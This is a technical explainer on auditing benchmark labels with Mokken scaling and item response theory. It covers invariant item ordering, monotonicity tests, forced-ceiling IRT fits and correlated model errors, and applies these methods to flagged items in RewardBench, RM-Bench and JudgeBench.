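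That check covers only the panel as a whole. In *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*, Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2011) liken inferring each person's order from the group's order to inferring John's height from his group's average. They also plotted two pairs of items that both have an H of 0.40, although the curves cross in only one pair. An auditor who saw only the coefficients couldn't tell which pair that was.

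H is also limited as evidence for monotone homogeneity. If the model holds, H can't be negative in the population, so a clearly negative value counts against the model. But a positive value can come from data that violate any of the three assumptions. For example, an item whose curve rises steeply overall but dips in one place may have a high H, because the rise outweighs the dip. Sijtsma and van der Ark found that many researchers still check only H. Of the recent articles they selected, 97% reported the coefficients, 32% reported a check of monotonicity, and 22% reported a check of invariant ordering.

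The later checks often change the conclusion. The heart patients' answers on low mood formed a strong scale, but several items had nearly identical curves. Under the strictest test of invariant ordering, only four of the 14 questions in the whole questionnaire showed no sign of violating it. *Construction of a questionnaire based on the Health Action Process Approach*, on how parents brush their children's teeth, reports a medium-strength scale of 27 items (H = 0.45) with no significant violations of monotonicity, but the items had no invariant order.

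### Two groups that disagree

Suppose a script picks a new set of errors for each level of a series. Level 1 has one false date, level 2 has two false figures, level 3 has three ungrammatical sentences, and level 4 has two false names and two ungrammatical sentences. The error counts rise from one to four, so the rule ranks level 3 below level 2.

Two hundred judges then compare each version with the original. Eighty of them are strict on facts and 120 are strict on style. Their answers for levels 1 to 4 are:

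| Answers | Strict on facts | Strict on style | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| 1101 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 0111 | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| 0101 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0011 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0001 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 0000 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Adding up the ones gives the number of judges who marked each level:

| Judges | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict on facts (80) | 34 | 64 | 38 | 74 |
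| Strict on style (120) | 28 | 50 | 100 | 112 |
| All (200) | 62 | 114 | 138 | 186 |

For the whole panel, the numbers rise from level to level, as the rule predicts. There are 40 Guttman errors against 103.2 expected, so H is 0.61. The lowest item H is 0.38, for level 3, and H is positive for every pair of items. For each level, the share of judges who marked it never falls as the rest score rises. By these standards, the series is a strong Mokken scale.

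But the fact-strict judges marked level 2 far more often than level 3. The label that ranks level 3 as the worse response follows the order of the style-strict judges, who are the majority. Had there been 120 fact-strict judges and 80 style-strict ones, the same responses could have supported the opposite label.

The disagreement is possible because the errors aren't nested: level 3 doesn't contain the false figures from level 2.

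### Checking the order step by step

Ligtvoet, van der Ark and colleagues (2010), in *Investigating an invariant item ordering for polytomously scored items*, propose a check called manifest invariant item ordering, which compares items two at a time. To compare levels 2 and 3 of the invented series, the auditor groups the judges by rest score, here their total over the other levels, 1 and 4. Within each group, the share that marked level 3 should be at least as large as the share that marked level 2.

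| Rest score | Judges | Marked level 2 | Marked level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 124 | 42% | 73% |
| 2 | 62 | 100% | 77% |

The order is reversed among the 62 judges who marked both level 1 and level 4. By default, the method ignores reversals smaller than 3 percentage points for yes-or-no answers and applies a one-sided t-test to the rest. This reversal is 23 points, with t about 4.2, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The check finds the reversal because level 1 contains a false date, and judges who marked that level are more likely to be strict on facts. Such judges make up over half of these 62 but only 40% of the panel.

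The result can depend on how finely the auditor divides the judges. Software usually merges small rest-score groups with their neighbours. If it required a third of the panel in each group, it would merge the 62 judges with the others, and the totals of 114 and 138 would no longer show the reversal. The auditor can guard against this by trying several minimum sizes. *First aid self-efficacy*, which tests a questionnaire on people's confidence in giving first aid, does so for monotonicity, with minimums of a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the sample.

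Another check compares how often judges mark two levels together. If every judge is at least as likely to mark level 3 as level 2, then at least as many judges should mark both levels 1 and 3 as mark both levels 1 and 2. This follows from local independence, under which a judge of strictness θ marks levels 1 and 3 with probability P₁(θ) × P₃(θ), and levels 1 and 2 with probability P₁(θ) × P₂(θ). The first probability is at least as large as the second for every judge, so it is also at least as large on average.

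For each pair of levels, the P(++) matrix contains the share of judges who marked both. If all judges share the constructed order, these shares never fall from left to right or from top to bottom.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | – | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Level 2 | 0.31 | – | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Level 3 | 0.24 | 0.44 | – | 0.69 |
| Level 4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.69 | – |

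The first row falls from 0.31 to 0.24, which shows the same reversal. The P(−−) matrix contains the share of judges who marked neither level, and its numbers should never rise along a row. None of its rows rise (the first is 0.43, 0.24 and 0.07), so this matrix shows no problem. The reversal is among judges who marked level 1, and the first row of P(−−) leaves them out, so an auditor needs both matrices.

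These matrices work for yes-or-no answers. If judges rate the damage on a scale of several points, the matrices compare single steps on the scale, not whole levels. Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark show that the curves for the average ratings can cross even when none of the curves for these steps do. With such ratings, the auditor should use the manifest check, which compares average ratings.

The coefficient Hᵀ summarises how consistently the judges order the levels. It is H calculated with rows and columns swapped, so the levels replace the respondents and the judges replace the items. Ligtvoet and colleagues intend it as a measure of how accurate the order is once the other check has found the order invariant. This condition matters because Hᵀ can be high even when groups of judges order some levels differently. In the invented series, Hᵀ is 0.68, far above the conventional minimum of 0.3,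 although the two groups reverse levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 4 are so far apart that agreement about them outweighs the disagreement about levels 2 and 3.

A low Hᵀ is more informative because it suggests that the items are too close together to order. *A Mokken scale analysis of the Kessler-6 screening measure* reports an Hᵀ of only 0.09 for six questions about distress answered by 6,450 older people in China, even though every item passed the monotonicity check. Several items' curves were almost identical. In an audit, this pattern would suggest that some levels are practically tied, so more data might never produce a clear order. By contrast, the first-aid questionnaire has an H of 0.83, an Hᵀ of 0.57 and no significant crossings.

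All these checks can miss groups that are equally strict overall. Suppose the 14 judges who answered 1101 had missed the false date at level 1 and answered 0101 instead. H would rise to 0.72, and neither the manifest check nor the matrices would show a reversal. The monotonicity check would show two small dips, neither significant. Yet the fact-strict judges would still mark level 2 more often, by 64 to 38, and the style-strict judges would still mark level 3 more often, by 100 to 50. The checks would miss this because, once those 14 judges miss the false date, levels 1 and 4 no longer help to separate the groups.

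The auditor can find this reversal by comparing the order between known groups of judges, which van Schuur lists as the first way to test double monotonicity. Among the fact-strict judges, 26 marked only level 2 and none marked only level 3, so a simple binomial test would detect the reversal. But the auditor has to think of the right groups, which might be professions or, when the judges are language models, model families. The auditor can also give all judges a few separate pairs with only factual errors or only stylistic ones and group them by those answers. Grouping them by their answers to the series under test would be circular, because judges who marked only level 2 would form a group that reverses the order by definition.

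The R package `mokken`, documented in *Mokken Scale Analysis* (2024), covers most of this work. Its `coefH` function calculates H with standard errors, `check.monotonicity` tests each level against the rest score, `check.iio` runs the manifest check and reports Hᵀ, and `check.pmatrix` produces the two matrices.

### Judgments nested within prompts

An audit normally covers many prompts, each with its own series and several judges. Pooling all the answers in one table can inflate H, just as it can inflate reproducibility. For example, the damage may be obvious in half of the series, where every judge marks all four levels, and invisible in the other half, where no judge marks any. H is then 1, even though no answer supports any order between the levels.

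Two-level Mokken scaling separates differences between judges from differences between series. *A two-step, test-guided Mokken scale analysis, for nonclustered and clustered data* (Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark, 2021) extends the analysis to clustered data, such as judges grouped by series. The two-level version calculates H both within and between judges. The within-judge coefficient counts an error when a judge marks level 2 of a series but misses level 3. The between-judge coefficient counts an error when one judge marks level 2 and a different judge of the same series misses level 3.

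If the two coefficients are nearly equal, the answers depend mainly on the series, as when the damage is obvious in some series and hidden in others. In the example with half obvious and half invisible damage, both coefficients are 1. If the between-judge coefficient is close to 0 and the within-judge coefficient is high, the answers depend mainly on who judged.

Resampling whole series, called the cluster bootstrap, is a reasonable way to get an interval for a simple share of choices, but using it for H would make an auditor too confident in the result. *Bias of Two-Level Scalability Coefficients and their Standard Errors* compares it with the delta method, a formula-based approximation. The estimates of H were unbiased, but the bootstrap consistently made their standard errors too small.

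Checks of invariant ordering have a similar problem if the columns of one table come from several series. Judges may mark level 2 of a medical answer more often than level 3 of a recipe, and an ordinary check would flag this as a reversal even though it doesn't contradict a rule that ranks levels only within a prompt. *Investigating the Invariant Ordering of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory* argues that the usual definition is of limited use for clustered items, and proposes a weak and a strong form of ordering for the clusters. For a benchmark that pairs only answers to the same prompt, it is simplest to check each series separately. This requires enough judges for every series, so an auditor with a fixed budget may learn more from a few series with several hundred judges each than from hundreds of series with five judges each.

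## Finding reversed labels with monotonicity tests and item response theory

Most auditors can't afford several hundred judges for every series. If a benchmark is already in use, they can instead search the response matrix of models and benchmark pairs for labels that strong models agree with less often than weak ones. A 1 means the model agreed with the label, either by giving the chosen response the higher reward or, if it is a language model acting as a judge, by picking that response.

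### Why agreement should rise with ability

Suppose a weak model picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, and a strong model does so 90% of the time. If the label is right, they agree with it 60% and 90% of the time. If the label is reversed, they agree with it only when they make a mistake, which is 40% and 10% of the time. In general, if p(θ) is the probability that a model of ability θ picks the better response, then

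agreement with a right label = p(θ)

agreement with a reversed label = 1 − p(θ)

So if p(θ) rises with ability, agreement with a reversed label has to fall. If the two responses are equally good, agreement should stay roughly constant, because greater ability doesn't favor either one.

Whether agreement with a label rises or falls as models get stronger matters more than the overall share of models that agree. Agreement might rise from 10% among weak models to 50% among strong ones on a difficult pair with a correct label, and fall from 50% to 10% on a pair with a reversed label. The average is the same for both pairs, so an auditor who looks only for labels with low average agreement can't distinguish them.

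### Three pairs scored by 80 models

Suppose 80 models have run on a benchmark. For each pair, the auditor sorts the models by rest score, the number of other pairs on which a model agrees with the label, and splits them into four groups of 20. The table shows, for three of the pairs, how many models in each group agreed with the label.

| Pair | Weakest 20 | Second 20 | Third 20 | Strongest 20 | Reading |
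|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | Sound |
| B | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Probably reversed |
| C | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 | Probably tied |

On pair B, agreement falls from 60% to 15%. The usual test for a difference between two shares uses the combined share of the two end groups, which is 15 of 40, or 0.375:

z = (0.60 − 0.15) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 2.9

If agreement were unrelated to ability, a fall this large would happen by chance on about one pair in 600. That is strong evidence about a pair the auditor already suspected, but weaker evidence about one found by searching thousands, because a benchmark with 3,000 tied pairs would produce about five such falls by chance.

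Pair C is harder to interpret. The end groups agree equally often, but with only 20 models in each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −31 to +31 points. The responses may be equally good, or the pair may be so difficult that every model guesses. The matrix can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to read the responses.

The auditor should look at the whole curve, because comparing only the end groups would miss some reversed labels. Suppose the chosen response contains a subtle error that only the strongest models detect, and the counts are 8, 13, 16 and 9. The end groups differ by only one model, but agreement falls from 16 models to 9 between the third group and the fourth.

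### Rest scores, isotonic curves and order tests

Rest-score regression estimates this curve by calculating the share of models that agree at each rest score, or in each group of similar rest scores. The rest score leaves out the tested pair so that the pair doesn't contribute to the measure of ability it is tested against. In a set of ten unrelated pairs of equal difficulty, each pair's results correlate at about 0.32 with the total because they are part of it, which would be enough to hide a modest fall in the curve. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the correlation is only 0.03.

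*Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* (Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma, 2015) explains that if agreement never falls as true ability rises, and results on different pairs are independent among equally able models, then agreement never falls as the rest score rises either. A real fall in the observed curve therefore means that at least one of these two assumptions is false, though a rising curve doesn't prove that both are true.

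Standard software is designed for questionnaires with hundreds of respondents, so it needs some adjustment here. Van der Ark's *Check of Monotonicity*, the manual page for the function in the `mokken` package, gives a default minimum rest-score group size of 50 when there are fewer than 150 respondents. With 80 models, this leaves a single group and nothing to compare it with, so the function can't find a violation on any pair. Setting the minimum to 20 gives the four groups in the table. The function also doesn't accept missing values, so every model must have a result on every pair.

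Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the data among all curves that never fall. When a group has a lower share than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no falls remain. Pair A already rises, so its fitted curve is the same as the data. On pair B, the algorithm merges all four groups into a flat line at 39%. Pair C also becomes flat, at 50%, but its data were already close to that line. The distance between the data and the fitted curve measures how badly the pair violates monotonicity.

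*Testing Manifest Monotonicity Using Order-Constrained Statistical Inference* (Tijmstra, Hessen and colleagues, 2013) turns this distance into a test. The test compares how probable the data are under the best-fitting curve that never falls and under the best-fitting curve without that restriction. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 0 for pair A, 10.8 for pair B and 0.4 for pair C. The p-value is obtained by simulation and should be roughly 0.005 for pair B, so the test rejects monotonicity for that pair.

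The test doesn't reject pair A or pair C, because a flat curve never falls. An auditor who removed only the pairs that failed would keep the ties. Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma also criticise such tests for their low power. To avoid false alarms, these tests check whether the data could come from an item with no relation to ability, which is implausible for most items designed to measure that ability.

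Their alternative is a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. Before seeing any data, they treat every order of the groups as equally likely. Four groups can be in 24 orders, and only one of them rises throughout, so it starts with a probability of 1/24. If the data raise this probability to f, then

Bayes factor for a rising curve = 23 × f / (1 − f)

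For pair A, f is about 0.57, so the Bayes factor is about 30, which is good support for a rising curve. For pair B, the Bayes factor is below 0.001. For pair C, it is about 0.6, which favours neither side by much. So the Bayes factor distinguishes the sound pair (A) from the tied one (C), which the likelihood-ratio test couldn't do.

Tijmstra and colleagues also define a hypothesis in which the curve rises up to some score and can take any shape above it. This hypothesis would suit the pair whose error only the strongest models detect. A test against such a specific alternative can find the fall in the curve with fewer respondents than a test against every possible violation.

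### Fitting a formula to each pair

Item response theory usually describes the curve with a formula. In the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which agreement reaches 50%. The discrimination a is the steepness of the curve, and a negative value means the curve falls. If the four groups of models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the best-fitting discriminations are about 0.75 for pair A, −0.71 for pair B and −0.04 for pair C.

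However, a 2PL curve with positive discrimination has to run from 0 to 1. Real curves often don't. A weak model that guesses between two responses agrees with the label half the time, and strong models may level off below 100% because of careless errors or an ambiguous pair. The four-parameter model, or 4PL, adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When discrimination is positive, the curve runs from the floor, c, for the weakest models to the ceiling, d, for the strongest. A difficult pair with a correct label has a high difficulty, b, but its ceiling is still near 1. A reversed label gives a low ceiling, because even an extremely strong model would rarely agree with it. If the ceiling is below the floor, the curve falls as models get stronger.

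Land and Bikel found that the estimated ceiling was an unreliable signal on its own. For one mislabelled item, their software's search stopped at a local optimum and returned a ceiling of 0.73, although a much lower one fitted better. The estimates also clustered at the extremes. Of 19,164 items, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999, so the ceiling couldn't be used to rank them.

They therefore fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and choose the best a, b and c each time. Their indicator is the difference in average log-likelihood per model:

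Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive value means the data look more like a curve that falls towards 0. On pair B, the best fit with the ceiling forced to 1 is a flat line, while forcing it to 0 allows a falling curve close to the data, so Δℓ is about 0.07. Δℓ is about −0.07 for pair A and about 0 for pair C.

Bad labels could distort the ability estimates, so Land and Bikel first estimate abilities using only items whose results correlate above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit every item separately. The first step excluded 97% of the items that the forced fits later flagged, so those items had little influence on the abilities used to judge them.

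### How often the flags are right

Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Before fitting, they removed 137 items on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which all the language models gave the same answer. The method can't test unanimous items because they have no curve to fit. A label that every model rejects may well be wrong, but an auditor has to find such labels by counting how many models disagree with each one.

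To check the flagged labels, they had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each one and judge whether it was right, wrong or a matter of taste. They then measured precision as the share of flagged labels judged wrong, excluding those judged a matter of taste.

| Ranking of suspicious items | Precision in the top 100 | Precision in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling contrast (Δℓ) | 98% | 95% |
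| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low 2PL discrimination | 95% | 72.5% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject a label works nearly as well as the forced-ceiling contrast and can be done in a spreadsheet. The contrast is more useful further down the list. Its average precision over the whole ranking is 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the count.

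The method flagged 874 items, and 81% of these were either mislabelled or matters of taste. Among unflagged items, the share was 3%. If that rate holds for all 18,290 unflagged items, about 550 of them are faulty, compared with about 710 of the flagged ones. An auditor who repaired only the flagged items would then leave over 40% of the faulty items in place.

Smaller panels of models produce more mistakes. When Land and Bikel kept every second model, precision in the top 100 hardly changed, at 97%, but it fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simply counting disagreements did slightly better, at 75%.

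Summarising a model by its average benchmark score assumes that the average contains all the information about the model's ability. Truong and colleagues prove that this assumption implies the Rasch model, in which all items have equally steep curves. Under the Rasch model, results on any two items should not be negatively correlated, so an item that correlates negatively with others is suspicious.

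The proof makes stronger assumptions than the method needs. Mokken's weaker model, monotone homogeneity, already rules out negative correlations between items, so the search for reversed labels remains valid even when items differ in steepness, as they surely do in real benchmarks.

Truong and colleagues use three signals:

- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. This statistic assumes that a model gets an item right when some underlying, normally distributed quantity passes a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between these quantities.
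- The scalability Z-score, which adds up the item's covariances with all other items and divides the sum by the variation expected from chance.
- The item-total correlation, which compares results on the item with total scores.

They first tried these on GSM8K, a set of school math problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three signals found the invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement, but each missed some that the others caught. Using the signals, an expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier reviewers had missed.

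For each of nine benchmarks, they then had people review the 50 questions with the lowest tetrachoric correlations. The reviewers included two medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the 50 questions had real flaws. These reviews are more independent evidence than GPT-5.4's verdicts, although the reviewers knew that the method had flagged the questions.

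Many of the flaws weren't wrong labels. For one GSM8K question with a correct answer of 7 dollars, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation lost the point. In a safety benchmark, a slang prompt asked for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", and models that took "bird" literally scored higher. Response patterns would flag both items, but an auditor would have to read them to see what to fix.

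Truong and colleagues recommend a panel of 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten organisations. On GSM8K, precision rose with both the number of models and the number of organisations that made them. The invented panel of 80 is therefore a realistic size, provided the models aren't all versions of the same few.

### Signed isotonic R²

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compare items with each other instead of with a rest score. For every two items, they fit an isotonic regression that predicts results on one from results on the other. They calculate R², the share of variance that the prediction explains, and attach the sign of Kendall's τ. An item's score is the average over all other items:

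Fit(i) = average over j of [sign of τ(i, j) × R²(i → j)]

A low score makes an item suspect. The sign matters because a reversed label can be just as predictable as a correct one. In the table of 80 models, grouping by rest score explains about 13% of the variance on both pair A and pair B, so an unsigned measure would rate them equally good.

The published formula allows only curves that never fall. For two items that move in opposite directions, the best such curve is flat, so R² is 0 and adding a minus sign has no effect. Hardy and colleagues say the score goes below 0 for wrong answer keys, but this can happen only if the software fits a falling curve when τ is negative. An auditor who implements the formula should check that the code does this.

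They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | High school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Human science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Average correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
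| Correlation with the rest score | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |

MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exams. The human test had 20 items and 106 respondents. The new coefficient clearly outperforms the 2PL on high school mathematics, but all four methods perform nearly the same on GSM8K. In repeated samples of 50 models and 200 items, the new coefficient had the best average rank of the many statistics tested, which is encouraging for small panels.

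The method has a small advantage over plain correlation because, when both items have two outcomes, the isotonic prediction has only two values and R² is the square of the ordinary correlation. It can capture curved relationships only when items have more than two possible scores, and in a benchmark where each ranking is either right or wrong, they don't.

The AUC values may also be too high. The lists of bad AI benchmark items come partly from Truong and colleagues, whose experts reviewed the questions that a correlation had flagged. A bad question that correlations miss would usually not have been reviewed, so it would count as good here.

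### Models checking labels meant for models

All these methods are circular, because they check the labels using rankings from the same models the benchmark is meant to evaluate. A model counts as strong because it agrees with the other labels, so the methods can show only that a label conflicts with the rest of the benchmark.

If someone reversed every label in a benchmark, every 1 in the matrix would become a 0 and every 0 a 1. Pair A's counts would change from 9, 12, 15 and 18 to 11, 8, 5 and 2. The weakest models would now have the highest rest scores, so the order of the groups would also reverse, and the auditor would see 2, 5, 8 and 11, which is still a rising curve. Every correlation between two pairs would also stay the same, so none of the correlation-based methods could detect that all the labels are wrong.

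In practice, most of the labels that define ability need to be right. Suppose a rule wrongly prefers short answers in 70 of the 100 pairs in a subset. Models that share this preference will score high on the subset, and the 30 right labels may look reversed. Land and Bikel reduce this risk by giving each model a single ability estimate across 32 subsets, which include over 6,000 mathematics questions with answers that people can check. This makes the test less circular, because a faulty rule in one subset can't easily redefine ability for the whole panel.

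However, a single ability causes problems if quality has several dimensions. Suppose reward models differ in how well they spot factual errors and in how much they like detail, and that these traits are unrelated. On one pair, the chosen response is more accurate and more detailed. On another, it is more accurate but shorter. If λ contains the weights of the two traits on each pair, Truong and colleagues' approximation gives the sign of the correlation between the pairs. For traits with equal variance, it is the sign of

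λ₁ · λ₂ = (1, 1) · (0.5, −1) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

The two pairs correlate negatively even though both labels are right. If most of the benchmark resembles the first pair, the second pair's label may look reversed.

Land and Bikel found a mild version of this. Compared with their own average, dedicated reward models did better on preference benchmarks and worse on factual questions. The deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5 of the standard deviation between models. This is probably too small to reverse many curves, but it can flatten them.

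Hardy and colleagues recommend analysing topics or subscales separately when a test measures several things. This is a problem for a benchmark with constructed labels, because the pairs in a subset often share a rule and so may share a fault. Rest scores from the whole benchmark protect against a bad rule in one subset, but only those from the same subset protect against differences in skill. It makes sense to calculate both and to read the pairs for which the results differ.

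### When strong models share a mistake

The basic argument assumed that stronger models are more likely to pick the better response on every pair. This assumption can fail even when ability has only one dimension and most labels are right.

Land and Bikel's panel included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts and independently answered correctly by two other experts. The forced-ceiling contrast still flagged six of the 165 questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models converged on the same wrong option. The question writers had designed the wrong options to look plausible to non-experts, and a model has to know a fair amount to find them plausible.

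One of the six is about which of four problems most often cause hidden errors in genomics data. The official answer includes two of them, and the leading alternative includes a third as well. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's answers were right and didn't check them, so a few of the six may actually be mislabeled. But they concede that response data can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one that strong models reject for the same bad reason. Only one GPQA question was among the 200 most suspicious items, so this problem was rare at the top of the list. It may be more common in benchmarks designed to exploit models' biases, as reward model benchmarks often are.

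Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an audit, which relies most on the strongest models.

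The same mechanism can hide reversed labels. If a rule labels the longer response as better and strong models also favour length, they will agree with its wrong labels, and the curve will rise as it would for correct ones. If GPT-5.4 has the same bias, checking flags against its verdicts won't reveal the problem either. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, so its own answers weren't producing the flags, but the other 113 models may not judge independently of it.

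Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine how far shared errors can be detected from models' answers without labels. They present models with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and don't reveal the mistake. An auditor who asks models about each pair of responses in both orders faces the same limit, because this exposes contradictions but not a consistent preference for the worse response.

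Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, which read the models' internal activations, mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They explain this with the formula

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

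where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term remains even if the errors are unrelated, so choosing more accurate models can matter more than choosing more varied ones.

### How many independent models there are

Correlation also makes the statistics look more certain than they are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would contain as much information as k correlated ones:

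effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The effective number of independent models is 2.2 for the nine models. With an average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli found an effective number of 2.0 on RewardBench.

We can't use 0.39 directly in the test for pair B, because the test depends on how similarly equally able models respond to the same pair, and part of the 0.39 may reflect questions that are difficult for everyone. But even a small correlation has a large effect. If models in the same group correlate at 0.1 on this pair, and models in different groups are independent, each group of 20 provides about as much information as seven independent models. The z-value then falls from 2.9 to 1.7, which is no longer convincing in a search through thousands of pairs.

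Land and Bikel removed near-duplicates, so that no two models in their panel had a correlation of 0.8 or more. They acknowledge that the effective number of models is still below 114. An auditor can go further by keeping one model per family, or by resampling whole families when calculating an interval. If pair B's fall depends on ten versions of one model in the strongest group, resampling by family will widen the interval.

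### What to do with a flag

Replacing flagged labels with the strong models' answers would be quick, but it would build the models' shared biases into the benchmark that is supposed to detect them, and future models with the same biases would score higher. The new labels would usually be right at the top of the list, where precision is 95% in the top 200. Further down, the replacements would increasingly turn ties into firm preferences and right labels into wrong ones.

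A majority of models can be wrong about a pair, so someone still has to read it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

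Land and Bikel describe their output as "a review queue and not a relabeling", and an auditor should treat every flag this way. Reviewers should compare the responses blind, with ties allowed, as in an audit of levels, and shouldn't know which response the strong models preferred. Mixing in some unflagged pairs helps keep reviewers from assuming that something is wrong and lets the auditor estimate how many bad labels the search missed.

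## What audits found in RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench

Of the 874 items that Land and Bikel flagged, 842 come from four benchmarks in which a model chooses between responses: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of them. The share of items flagged ranges from under 1% in one subset to 32% in another, and much of this variation comes from the rule that assigned the labels.

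| Subset | Labelling rule | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat-Hard | An answer beats a copy with injected errors; the chosen response has the plainer style | 112 of 349 (32%) |
| RM-Bench Chat-Easy | Same rule; the chosen response has the richer style | 43 of 292 (15%) |
| RM-Bench Chat-Normal | Same rule; both responses have the same style | 44 of 326 (13%) |
| RM-Bench Code | A program that passes unit tests beats one that fails | 196 of 1,729 (11%) |
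| RM-Bench Safety | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones beats the reverse | 125 of 2,432 (5%) |
| RM-Bench Math | A matching final answer beats one that doesn't match | 76 of 3,974 (2%) |
| RewardBench 2 PreciseIF | A response that passes a verifier beats three that fail | 23 of 112 (21%) |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | An answer to the prompt beats answers to rewritten prompts | 42 of 406 (10%) |
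| RewardBench 2 Factuality | Two language models agree on which answers are accurate | 37 of 380 (10%) |
| RewardBench 2 Math | The majority answer beats three others; people check each item | 13 of 147 (9%) |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | GPT-4o applies written criteria for when to refuse; people check items | 24 of 328 (7%) |
| JudgeBench Knowledge | The answer matches the key of an older exam dataset | 14 of 97 (14%) |
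| JudgeBench Math | The answer matches the key of an older dataset | 3 of 41 (7%) |
| JudgeBench Reasoning | The answer matches the key of an older dataset | 3 of 66 (5%) |
| JudgeBench Coding | The program passes an older dataset's tests | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| RewardBench Chat | The stronger model's answer, or the higher-rated one, wins | 26 of 196 (13%) |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | The higher-rated answer wins, or the one that follows the original instruction | 41 of 412 (10%) |
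| RewardBench Safety | The appropriate refusal or answer wins | 15 of 398 (4%) |
| RewardBench Reasoning | Correct code or mathematics beats a faulty version | 4 of 1,120 (under 1%) |

Across all the benchmarks, 81% of flagged items were faulty (mislabelled or a matter of taste), compared with 3% of unflagged ones. If these rates held in Chat-Hard, about 28% of its items would be faulty.

The counts also leave out some bad items. Land and Bikel removed 137 items because the most common answer was invalid or a tie, and 120 of these came from RM-Bench's code and math subsets. They also removed 27 items whose label every language model rejected. When they read these, they judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste. Fifteen of the 27 were hard chat comparisons from RM-Bench.

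### Short correct answers against long faulty ones

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to test whether reward models prefer style to substance. Critics had argued that training with PPO and similar algorithms makes responses look better without making them better, and a reward model that likes length and formatting would have this effect. Crossing the three styles of the correct answer with those of the faulty one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

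| | Concise rejected response | Detailed rejected response | Detailed rejected response with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise chosen response | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed chosen response | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed chosen response with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

An advantage of the design is that each style occurs equally often with correct and faulty content, so a reward model that always prefers the richer style gets every Easy comparison right and every Hard one wrong. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Liu and colleagues concluded that many reward models are closer to "style preference models".

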